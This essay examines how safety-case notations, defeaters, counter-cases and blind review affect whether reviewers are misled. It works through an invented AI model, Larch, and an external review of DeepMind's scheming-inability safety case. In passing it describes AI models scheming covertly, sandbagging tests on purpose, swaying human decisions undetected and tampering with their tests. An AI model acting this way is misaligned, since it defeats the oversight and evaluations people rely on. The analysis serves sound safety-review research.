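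A GSN version of the paragraph starts with the top goal that Larch is safe to release. That goal needs a context element defining "safe" and stating who will get the model. The paragraph includes neither, so the element stays empty until the developer fills it.

The next step is to add a strategy. The paragraph's argument seems to be that Larch can't cause severe harm, so the natural strategy is to go through the kinds of severe harm one at a time. Biological weapons and cyberattacks each get their own goal. The paragraph contains nothing about cyberattacks, so that goal gets a hollow diamond.

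The last step is to attach the evidence.

| Label | Element | Text | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Larch is safe to release | |
| C1 | Context | Meaning of "safe" and "release": not stated | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each kind of severe harm | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | Larch gives no meaningful help with building a biological weapon | S1 |
| G3 | Goal, undeveloped | Larch gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks | S1 |
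| G4 | Goal | Larch's safeguards are robust | G2 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report on six weeks of expert attacks | G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Virology test results | G2 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Filter test results, 99 percent blocked | G4 |
| Sn4 | Solution | Staffing records, 200 engineers | G4 |

The diagram has no element for pride, confidence or the "world-class" team, and "we tested it again" adds nothing once the test results have their own circles. The company's reputation is also left out. An author determined to include it could add the goal "The developer has an excellent safety record", but would then have to draw an arrow from it to something, and a reviewer could ask what it supports.

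The rewriting is most useful for showing the undeveloped goal, G3. A reader could easily finish the original paragraph without thinking about cyberattacks.

However, the diagram includes G3 only because whoever drew it was trying to be fair. A developer could just as correctly write "Argue over all identified harms" and add a context element that lists only biological weapons. This is close to normal practice. The sample GSN elements in *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* (2005) include the strategy "Argument by elimination of all hazards" and the context "All Identified System Hazards". Graydon observes that most safety arguments move in this way from identified hazards to all hazards, and that an accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute them.

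### The same pitch in CAE

CAE keeps the claims and the evidence, but each arrow now needs a reason. These are the reasons that would make the paragraph work:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful help with biological weapons | Six weeks of expert attacks | No real attacker will be more skilled or more persistent than these experts |
| No meaningful help with biological weapons | Virology score below human experts | A model that knows less than an expert cannot help a beginner |
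| Safeguards are robust | Filter blocked 99 percent of harmful requests | Attackers will give up before a request gets through |
| Safeguards are robust | 200 engineers worked on safety | Large teams build robust safeguards |

The second argument is false, since beginners often learn from people who aren't experts. The third is doubtful. If each harmful request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The GSN version had the same gaps, but its unlabelled arrows hid them.

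An author can still hide a gap by writing an argument that only repeats the claim. CAE's rules allow "Extensive testing demonstrates robustness", for example.

### What survives both rewritings

The vague words did not change. Nobody has specified how much help counts as "meaningful" or what a "robust" safeguard can withstand, so a developer can decide both after seeing the results.

The GSN version also keeps the staffing figure, although the number of engineers is very weak evidence of whether a filter works. The notation even makes the figure look somewhat more important, because it appears in the same kind of circle as six weeks of expert attacks. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) lists among GSN's limits that it can't show which piece of evidence the author relies on most. Hobbs prepared safety cases at the software company BlackBerry QNX.

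Neither diagram can reveal the worst omission. Suppose a second team, which the paragraph doesn't mention, did get detailed weapons instructions out of Larch. Every sentence about the first team would still be true, and both diagrams would look the same. A mandatory field listing every team that attacked the model would have exposed the omission, but neither notation has one.

Some researchers want to go further and turn safety arguments into formal logic that a computer can check. This would not help much with Larch, because a proof checker cannot detect when a word changes meaning partway through an argument. In Graydon's fictional example, banks are next to rivers and the Desert Bank is a bank, so the checker accepts the conclusion that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The meaning of "safe" could shift in the same way in an AI safety case, from "failed to help our testers" at the bottom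 of the diagram to "unlikely to harm anyone" at the top.

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising such arguments and found that none had substantial evidence of a benefit.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a search for bad reasoning in real safety cases. The team collected eight public cases and picked three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two team members read each case separately and noted every step that looked faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which steps were fallacies.

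| Safety case | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Swiss store for radioactive waste | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3, one later dropped | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic control for all European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

More than half of the fallacies in the aircraft spacing case were what the reviewers called using the wrong reasons, meaning that the evidence didn't support the claim above it. One goal was the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises supporting it were only claims that somebody had specified parts of the training. The problem is the same as with Larch's 200 engineers, but here it occurred in a real safety case that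 used GSN properly.

The third case argued that European airspace would be safe because each of its regions would be. Both reviewers objected that this ignored what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

According to the waste store's case, the site would meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. The reviewers' criticisms were milder, for example that the case gave no evidence for its claim to treat uncertainties in a "pessimistic or conservative" way.

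Both reviewers independently spotted only 8 of the 45 agreed fallacies, but this probably understates their reliability. In the aircraft spacing case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were instances of the same bad inference. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while Reviewer A flagged it only a few times. If that inference is counted once, the case's total falls to 15. A single bad step can also fit several definitions of a fallacy, as Graydon notes, so perfect agreement was unlikely.

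But both reviewers missed flaws. In the aircraft spacing case, each found two instances of ambiguous language that the other did not. On the two pages about European airspace, they listed 10 and 8 flaws, with 4 in common, so together they found 14. If they worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, a rough estimate of the total is about 20. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so the true number could well be higher.

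Greenwell and colleagues then used five general catalogues to compile a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to watch for. They assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals or deliberate deception, so they left out fallacies of those kinds, including "style over substance" and the straw man. They also left out wishful thinking, which includes arguing from a vested interest, because nobody was likely to do it openly.

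These choices make the study much less useful for judging whether GSN protects a reviewer against an advocate, though they may have been sensible for a list meant to help honest engineers catch their own mistakes. The list still includes some tricks an advocate might use, such as verbose argument, vagueness and ignoring available counter-evidence.

### Why the counts can't rank the notations

The two GSN cases had about three and seven fallacies per page, and the prose case had about one in eleven pages, but these rates are almost no evidence about GSN.

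Different people wrote the three cases about different systems, and the two GSN cases were preliminary. The reviewers read only the GSN parts of those two documents, which also contained prose, so some of the evidence they found missing may have been elsewhere in the documents.

A high flaw count could even be a point in GSN's favour, because the reviewers could count only the flaws they noticed, and a bad inference may be easier to notice when an arrow points at it. Just as many flaws might have gone unnoticed in prose. Both reviewers called the waste store's case the most compelling of the three, which could mean that its reasoning was better or its writing more persuasive.

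Greenwell and colleagues wanted to know whether fallacies are common in safety cases, and their sample is decent evidence that they are. They didn't set out to compare notations.

### What GSN does to the person writing

GSN may also change how authors think. Hobbs presented an experiment at a safety conference in Brighton in 2016 on whether notation influences the structure of people's arguments (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). Hobbs later called the result "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports what one already believes. The suggested reason is that a GSN author starts with the goal "the system is safe" and then looks for support.

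This cautious summary comes from the person who ran the experiment. It concerns the people who write safety cases, so it isn't evidence of whether reviewers are easier to fool. The explanation is plausible, but it applies to prose too, since the writer of the Larch paragraph also began with the conclusion.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that better practice doesn't require new notations or tools. It warns that people who treat a safety case as paperwork tend to write it after the system is finished, when the case is prone to confirmation bias. Larch's diagram would be a good example, because it came from a finished sales pitch.

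### Text, tables and diagrams

Holloway, who also worked on the 2006 study, finds GSN diagrams hard to use and suspects that other people who prefer words do too. He rewrote one small GSN argument about a control system in five text formats: ordinary prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", a numbered outline, a two-column proof as in school geometry, and nested brackets as in the programming language LISP.

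At one point, the ordinary prose version states that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the other versions have "eliminated" instead of the second "identified". This is presumably a typo, but it turns a demanding claim into one that is true by definition, and it is easy to miss. It would be easier to see in the outline, which states the claim once, on its own line.

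Holloway expected safety engineers to eventually settle on text supported by diagrams, as lawyers and philosophers have. That hadn't happened by 2024, at least among the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). Seventeen had used a structured notation such as GSN, and 13 had used narrative reports. Many liked structured notations. One said a safety case had been "a way to quickly structure a lot of that information", which until then had been spread over hundreds of pages. Four had negative views, and one of them complained that the notation's extra parts distract from premises and reasoning.

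The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and most had both written and reviewed safety cases. Their opinions are good evidence that notations help people organise material, but weaker evidence that notations help a reviewer resist a misleading case, because people who had been misled might not know it.

Experiments on security risk assessments give a reason to be wary of such opinions. These assessments record which attackers could exploit which weaknesses, using either tables or diagrams. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, compared the two formats by asking groups of 69 and 83 students questions such as which assets a given incident could harm. Students with tables did better on simple questions, and in some cases on complex ones. In two earlier studies by some of the same researchers, students rated visual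 methods as more effective than textual ones even though the two worked about equally well.

*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017), a follow-up study with 61 professionals, added a third format, a diagram with text labels. About one in seven answers was wrong with either the table or the labelled diagram, compared with about three in seven with a diagram that relied on icons. The table group also found more of the correct answers than either diagram group.

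GSN diagrams contain a lot of text, so they are more like the labelled diagram than the one with icons. These experiments also tested whether people could look things up, but a reviewer can find all the evidence under a goal without noticing that most of it is irrelevant.

### From reading the diagram to criticising it

Kelly's review process for GSN has four steps. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks that the diagram follows the rules, and then checks that it is complete and clear enough to judge. The reviewer does not ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusion until the last step.

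Kelly describes reviewers who have to extract an argument from a long document and may end up commenting mainly on its presentation. The best case for GSN as a protection against persuasion is that a diagram spares reviewers most of this work, leaving them more time to criticise the argument itself.

It is unclear how often reviewers use the time that way. All 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed relied on review, but only 5 described checking one inference at a time whether the premises support the conclusion. This check would catch an irrelevant premise, such as Larch's staffing records, that a reviewer would miss by only making sure that every goal has something underneath it.

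### Language models as reviewers

Checking every arrow is tedious, so it is an obvious job for an AI system. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four existing GSN cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of a self-driving system. The researchers converted the diagrams into structured prose and asked for a separate review for each of Kelly's four steps. With three prompt styles and five runs each, this produced 960 reviews.

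The models gave most cases a middling score, but they did not agree on which cases were better. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The models' comments were more useful than their scores, particularly when the prompt spelled out the steps to follow. In the pump's safety case, the goal that the system mitigates "overinfusion" had no support. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested what evidence to add. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also identified it, but wrongly flagged the "underinfusion" goal, which did have support, apparently because the two goals had the same label.

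All four models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, sometimes missed unsupported goals and sometimes referred to things that weren't in the case. This was a poor result, because an unsupported goal is the flaw that GSN makes easiest to see. But these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do much better.

The study's main limitation is that nobody had a list of the real flaws in the four cases, and a newer model would not fix that. One of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, so a fluent review that missed the worst problem could have scored well on all three.

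### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested whether GSN or CAE makes reviewers harder to mislead. Holloway wrote in 2008 that a fair comparison of notations would be very difficult and had apparently not been done. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would look for planted fallacies, but the trials were meant to test whether their list of fallacies helped, rather than a notation.

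In a direct test, researchers would write two safety cases for one system, an honest one and a misleading one that leaves out a failed test and fills the gap with irrelevant premises. They would write three versions of each case, one in prose, one in GSN and one in CAE. Each reviewer would see one version, chosen at random, and decide whether to approve the system.

Honest cases matter as much as misleading ones in a trial of whether GSN protects reviewers against persuasion. Holloway asks whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. If GSN made reviewers reject more cases of both kinds, it would look protective in a trial that used only misleading cases.

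If half of all reviewers approve the misleading case in prose and 30 percent approve it in GSN, the trial would need about 93 reviewers for each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and as many again for the honest case. Labunets and colleagues recruited 61 professionals for an online test of 12 questions, so most of the reviewers would probably have to be students.

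## Formats that require doubts to be stated

Hobbs suspected that GSN encourages confirmation bias because people using it start from the conclusion they want. Critics make the same objection to safety cases in any notation. One remedy is a format that requires authors to state the reasons to doubt their own case and address each one.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

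BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod aircraft, had recently written a safety case for it. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so people assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

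In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases. One was that they were "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to argue that a platform was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. He gave the same warning about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

However, bias in the search for evidence explains only part of the failure. Writing a doubt down does no good if nobody has to resolve it before the aircraft flies. The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, H73, but did not properly assess it. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the safety case left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The customer signed off the case anyway, during what Haddon-Cave describes as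 a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias first among the problems it attributes to her. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she had not shown that safety cases don't work, and that she gave too much space to Nimrod. That seems fair, since one disaster can't show how often bias ruins a safety case. Habli and colleagues dismiss some other criticisms as resting on false premises, but they call the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when people use them properly.

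Reviewers can have the same bias. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, describe a reviewer who trusts the company, knows that the system has worked before, and so notices only what supports the case. They propose that reviewers give every piece of evidence two scores, one for how strongly they believe it is sufficient and one for how strongly they believe it isn't. A reviewer might enter 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for "don't know". They want both scores because a reviewer who looks only for faults may develop the opposite bias and reject good evidence. They illustrate the method with examples but don't test it on reviewers.

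### Writing the doubts into the case

Eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set out in 2015, adds doubts to GSN as separate elements called defeaters. Defeaters come in three types, according to what they attack. The examples here use Larch, the invented AI model whose sales pitch became a GSN diagram.

| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
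|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A second team got weapons instructions out of Larch, so it does give meaningful help |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Larch scored below the experts, but beginners can learn from people who aren't experts |
| Undermining | The evidence | The testers ran the virology test on an earlier version of Larch |

If a rebutting defeater holds, the claim is false. If one of the other two holds, the claim may still be true, but the author has lost a reason to believe it.

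Authors must then either answer the defeater or leave it in the diagram as a residual risk. A safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, includes the claim that a large graphite block will safely absorb the particle beams when operators have to get rid of them. The defeater is that an unusually dense beam might overheat the block. The authors answer that the block can take the heat of a beam and has time to cool down after each one. They also explain why these two facts are enough together, and cite a protocol that prevents an experiment from starting while the block may be too hot.

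Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed around 2020, makes similar demands of safety cases written in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) form. The author must keep working on the case until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Any doubt that survives needs a risk assessment, and somebody has to accept that risk openly. Under this rule, hazard H73 would have delayed the whole Nimrod safety case.

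The method also uses counter-cases, which are structured arguments, with their own claims and evidence, that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system is dangerous. Even if Larch is harmless, someone could write one against Larch's safety case by showing that six weeks of attacks reveal little about what attackers could do in a year.

### 105 doubts about a particle accelerator

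A beam in the Large Hadron Collider carries enough energy to damage the machine, so a protection system monitors the beams and diverts them into a graphite block when something goes wrong. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people who used eliminative argumentation to write a safety case for that system from 12 public documents. Three worked for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in such cases, and the fourth was a doctoral student.

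The finished case had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters. It took 91.9 working days, less than half a year's work for one person, and the protection system it covered cost roughly 200 million dollars.

Three senior experts from CERN, which runs the accelerator, then reviewed the case. They agreed that all 102 defeaters the team had rated as relevant were relevant, and decided that two of the three it had dismissed were relevant too. They also turned three of the team's claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. The team had therefore recognised 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, or 94 percent.

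That figure is probably too high, because it counts only doubts that the team or the experts thought of. If there were 20 more that nobody thought of, the true figure would be 80 percent. The experts also worked through the team's list instead of first writing their own, so they may have missed whatever the list missed. Three CERN engineers co-wrote the study, which makes the review less independent than it sounds.

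Ten of the confirmed defeaters concerned risks that the public documents didn't cover in detail. Viger and colleagues take this as a sign that writing the case was useful. But CERN may have dealt with those risks in its internal files, and the study doesn't establish that any of them changed how CERN runs the machine.

The team members had each written about one part of the protection system. At joint reviews they found six places where one part depended on another, and all six came up under a defeater. For example, the equipment that absorbs lost beams can cope with a normal beam, but it can't control whether the beam is normal. Asking what would happen if it wasn't led to a colleague's section on beam monitoring, which had the answer. The European airspace safety case that Greenwell and colleagues examined had a gap at a dependency of this kind, the handover between regions.

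The authors had no stake in the answer, because the accelerator was already running and didn't need their approval. The study is decent evidence that skilled, disinterested people can find many doubts with modest effort, but we can learn little from it about a developer that wants to release a product.

### Six reviewers and one AI safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was a closer match. It argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Google DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model lacked at least one.

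Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed this safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, unlike METR with Anthropic. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

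Each reader first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the points later developed in the structured review, and the readers could already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. The notes also included a few points that the structured review did not cover. One was that the case treats scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. Another was that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

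It is hard to say how much the method added. The six readers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so even their "unstructured" reading differed from an ordinary reader's. Barrett and colleagues also don't count how many findings came from each stage.

The structured steps seem to have added detail that a quick reading would probably miss. The reviewers found that nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file. They estimated that the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the argument, and that two others were weak evidence against it.

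The reviewers also checked the sources for a claim the case depends on, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The case's diagram labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees.

The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike crash is a good example, with estimated losses of 2 billion dollars or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at a billion dollars or 100 deaths. They had to write that definition because the safety case didn't include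 one.

Other basic information was missing. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. The second distinction matters because a deployed system can supply what the model lacks. Poor situational awareness may not limit a model if an engineer puts the network layout in its instructions.

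Two reviewers also weighed the test results by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without stealth fails a stealth test 95 percent of the time, and a model with stealth fails 5 percent of the time. A reviewer who was 50 percent confident that the model lacks stealth would be 95 percent confident after seeing it fail. But a stealthy model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging raises its failure rate to 40 percent, the same result leaves the reviewer only 70 percent confident.

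The reviewers gave no numbers of their own because they thought figures would be too subjective. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these tasks and weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. The two who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its output "not directly useful".

### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case contains three objections to relying on the tests: their coverage is narrow, the model may have sandbagged, and testing a model from the outside cannot give enough assurance when the possible harm is severe. Safety engineers often want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. To show that with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure.

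The second argument is against relying on human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can check, and reviewers get tired or come to trust the machine. It also uses the developer's own results, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected.

The third is that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Google DeepMind would also have to show that it controls changes to the model after testing, that nobody, including the model, has tampered with the tests, and that someone has the authority to stop a release.

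All three counter-cases seem to identify real gaps. But counter-cases have an advantage over safety cases, because a safety case fails if any one of its parts does. The first counter-case makes six separate arguments, any of which would be enough to defeat the safety case. If the safety case were sound, and each argument independently had a 15 percent chance of wrongly convincing a reviewer, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.85^6).

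Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. They also held Google DeepMind's safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether the company had used it for one or had published it as research. They describe the gaps as typical of the field and praise the case as unusually explicit. Probably no safety case for a frontier model would pass that standard today, so a reviewer who applied it would reject good and bad cases alike.

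Neither this study nor the one on the accelerator had a control group, such as a similar team given the same time and documents but no defeaters or counter-cases. Bloomfield also helped create both CAE and Assurance 2.0, so he was testing his own method.

### Safety cases or risk reports

Haddon-Cave wanted to remove the bias at its source by renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that they are about managing risk. The name didn't catch on even in British military aviation. *MASSC*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, still uses the old term, though it has a chapter on the pitfalls that the Nimrod case illustrates. Sujan et al. (2016) suggested something similar for healthcare, where they thought safety cases might work best as an account of the risks rather than as proof to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

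In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that writing a safety case for an AI model will distort researchers' thinking, because it requires them to argue that the model is safe. He expects this to be worse at a company that will go ahead whether or not the case is good. He proposes that companies instead publish a risk report that includes the strongest arguments on both sides, incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the evidence can't rule out. The report wouldn't need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

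Greenblatt also sets out the main objection, about the burden of proof. Evidence will be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for more. The natural conclusion is then that a company should stop if it has to make a safety case and can't, but that it can carry on if it only has to report evidence of risk. He agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would make anyone act. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, alongside a critique of it.

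A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that the label would much change what people write, and experience so far supports that doubt. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports but organises them around claims that the risk is low, and one of them contained the staff survey that METR thought overstated. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on a 104-page Anthropic risk report, notes that some risks are conspicuously missing and proposes a section headed "Risks Not Considered".

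Besides giving the report a new title, Greenblatt lists what it must contain and would ideally have outsiders with full access write it. The required contents and the outside authors could each matter even if the title has no effect. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats by having people write both about the same system.

### Doubts the author can answer

When a format requires defeaters, an advocate can list only the doubts it can answer well and leave out the rest. The result may be more persuasive than a case that states no doubts, because the author appears self-critical.

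Suppose there are 12 serious doubts about a system and the developer can answer nine of them. It lists only those nine, and the reviewer sees a good answer to each. If an outsider picked five of the 12 at random instead, that would be a better test, because there is an 84 percent chance that the developer couldn't answer at least one of them.

Google DeepMind appears to have raised difficult doubts about its own safety case. The reviewers' list of logical problems has 20 defeaters, and the reviewers noted that the developer had already raised ten of them. These include the chance that the model had underperformed on the tests and the small number of humans it was compared with. The developer left the ten unresolved and said only that it expected its case to hold for the near future.

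The ten that it hadn't raised include some of the most damaging, such as the mismatch between a very broad main claim and a much narrower argument. The omissions look more like honest blind spots than strategic selection. But the authors were writing a research paper, and might have been less candid if a release had depended on it.

Reviewers can make it harder for an advocate to choose which doubts to mention by requiring answers to a standard list of defeaters, such as sandbagging, tests on the wrong version of the model, and risks outside the stated scope. The advocate would then have to address those doubts or leave a visible gap, though a standard list can't include problems specific to one system. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to decide for themselves which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's view, so that the developer's list doesn't influence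 them.

Language models could supply more doubts with little effort. Viger and colleagues report that engineers found model-written doubts helpful and considered a broader range of doubts as a result. They argue that using a model to raise doubts is safer than using it to write the case, because invented evidence creates false confidence, while an invented doubt mostly just takes time to dismiss.

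The most thorough option is to have outsiders write the defeaters and counter-cases, but developers may not want to allow the time this takes. Google DeepMind intended its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, and the outside review took three months.

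## Hiding authors' identities in peer review

Templates, notations and defeaters all change what an advocate writes. Scientific journals use a restriction that hides who wrote a text without changing the text. Before deciding whether to accept a paper, a journal or conference asks other researchers to review it. It can hide the authors' names from those reviewers and even from its own editors, and the reviewers' names from the authors.

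| Type of review | Do reviewers know the authors? | Does the editor know the authors? | Do authors know the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-blind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double-blind | No | Yes | No |
| Triple-blind | No | Not until after the first decision | No |

Brodie, Frainer and colleagues propose in *Equity in science* that journals adopt this version of triple-blind review. When authors at six fisheries journals could choose their type of review, they chose triple-blind for only 30 of 28,970 submissions, according to *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals*.

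Hiding authors' names might stop reviewers from favouring famous authors, make reviewers agree with each other more often, or make their scores better at predicting which papers turn out well. Most experiments measure only the effect on favouritism.

### One paper under different names

The simplest experiment is to send many reviewers the same paper and vary the name on it. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) describes one by Kanu Okike and colleagues, who wrote a fake study of communication and safety during surgery and planted five subtle errors in it. An orthopaedics journal sent it out for review. Of the 119 reviewers who responded, 62 saw the names of prestigious authors and the rest saw no names.

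*Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that reviewers who saw the authors' names recommended acceptance 87 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who did not. Because there were so few reviewers, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 33 percentage points. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods higher, although the methods were identical in both versions.

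The trial's registration, the University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, shows that the researchers expected famous names to make reviewers miss more errors. But both groups found about the same number, so the names seem to have changed the verdict without making reviewers read less carefully. A safety reviewer could similarly find all the flaws in a well-known developer's case and then excuse them.

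*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger version that used a real paper. The paper was by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited 3,299 people to review it. The main comparison covers 313 of them, who saw no author's name before they received the paper. Their copies then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

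| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The famous name helped and the unknown name hurt, and both effects were very large. But journals usually name the author in the invitation, and that changes who agrees to review. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5 percent of those who replied said yes, compared with 28.5 percent for Inoua. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder, which offset part of the penalty. Inoua's remaining disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was significant.

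An experiment with one paper can't show whether names help reviewers agree on which papers are better, but it does show how agreement can mislead. Based on the figures in the table, two random reviewers would agree on whether to reject the anonymous version about 50 percent of the time. Showing Smith's name raised this to about 65 percent.

### Trials with real submissions

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a test of blinding on 500 papers submitted to a computing conference on web search and data mining, which Tomkins and Zhang chaired. Nearly all the papers had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not.

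For papers of similar quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top technology company by 2.10. A famous author would therefore raise a 25 percent chance of a positive review to 35 percent, and a top technology company would raise it to 41 percent. A female author multiplied the odds by 0.78, but this result could easily be due to chance.

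These multipliers may be too high. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods. One weakness is that Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the scores of its two blind reviewers, which are noisy. If famous authors write better papers on average, then when two papers have the same score, the famous author's is probably better. A reviewer who ignored the names would still tend to rate it higher, and the analysis would count that as favouritism.

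Names also mattered before anyone had read a paper. Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to review. Those who could see names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who could not, and they favoured papers from top institutions. After all the scores were in, the conference showed everyone the names. Reviewers who had been blind then changed 41 scores, and those who had seen the names from the start changed 32, a difference that could be chance. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a name has less influence on someone who has already committed to a judgment. A safety reviewer could therefore score an argument before learning who wrote it.

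By far the largest trial at a journal took place at *Functional Ecology* between 2019 and 2022 and covered 1,432 papers that went to reviewers. Every author had to submit an anonymous version, and the journal added the names back to a random half. Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023) report in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* that papers without names got lower ratings on average and fewer invitations to revise. Authors from richer countries and countries with better English did worse without their names, while authors from elsewhere did about equally well either way. Blinding had no effect on differences between men and women.

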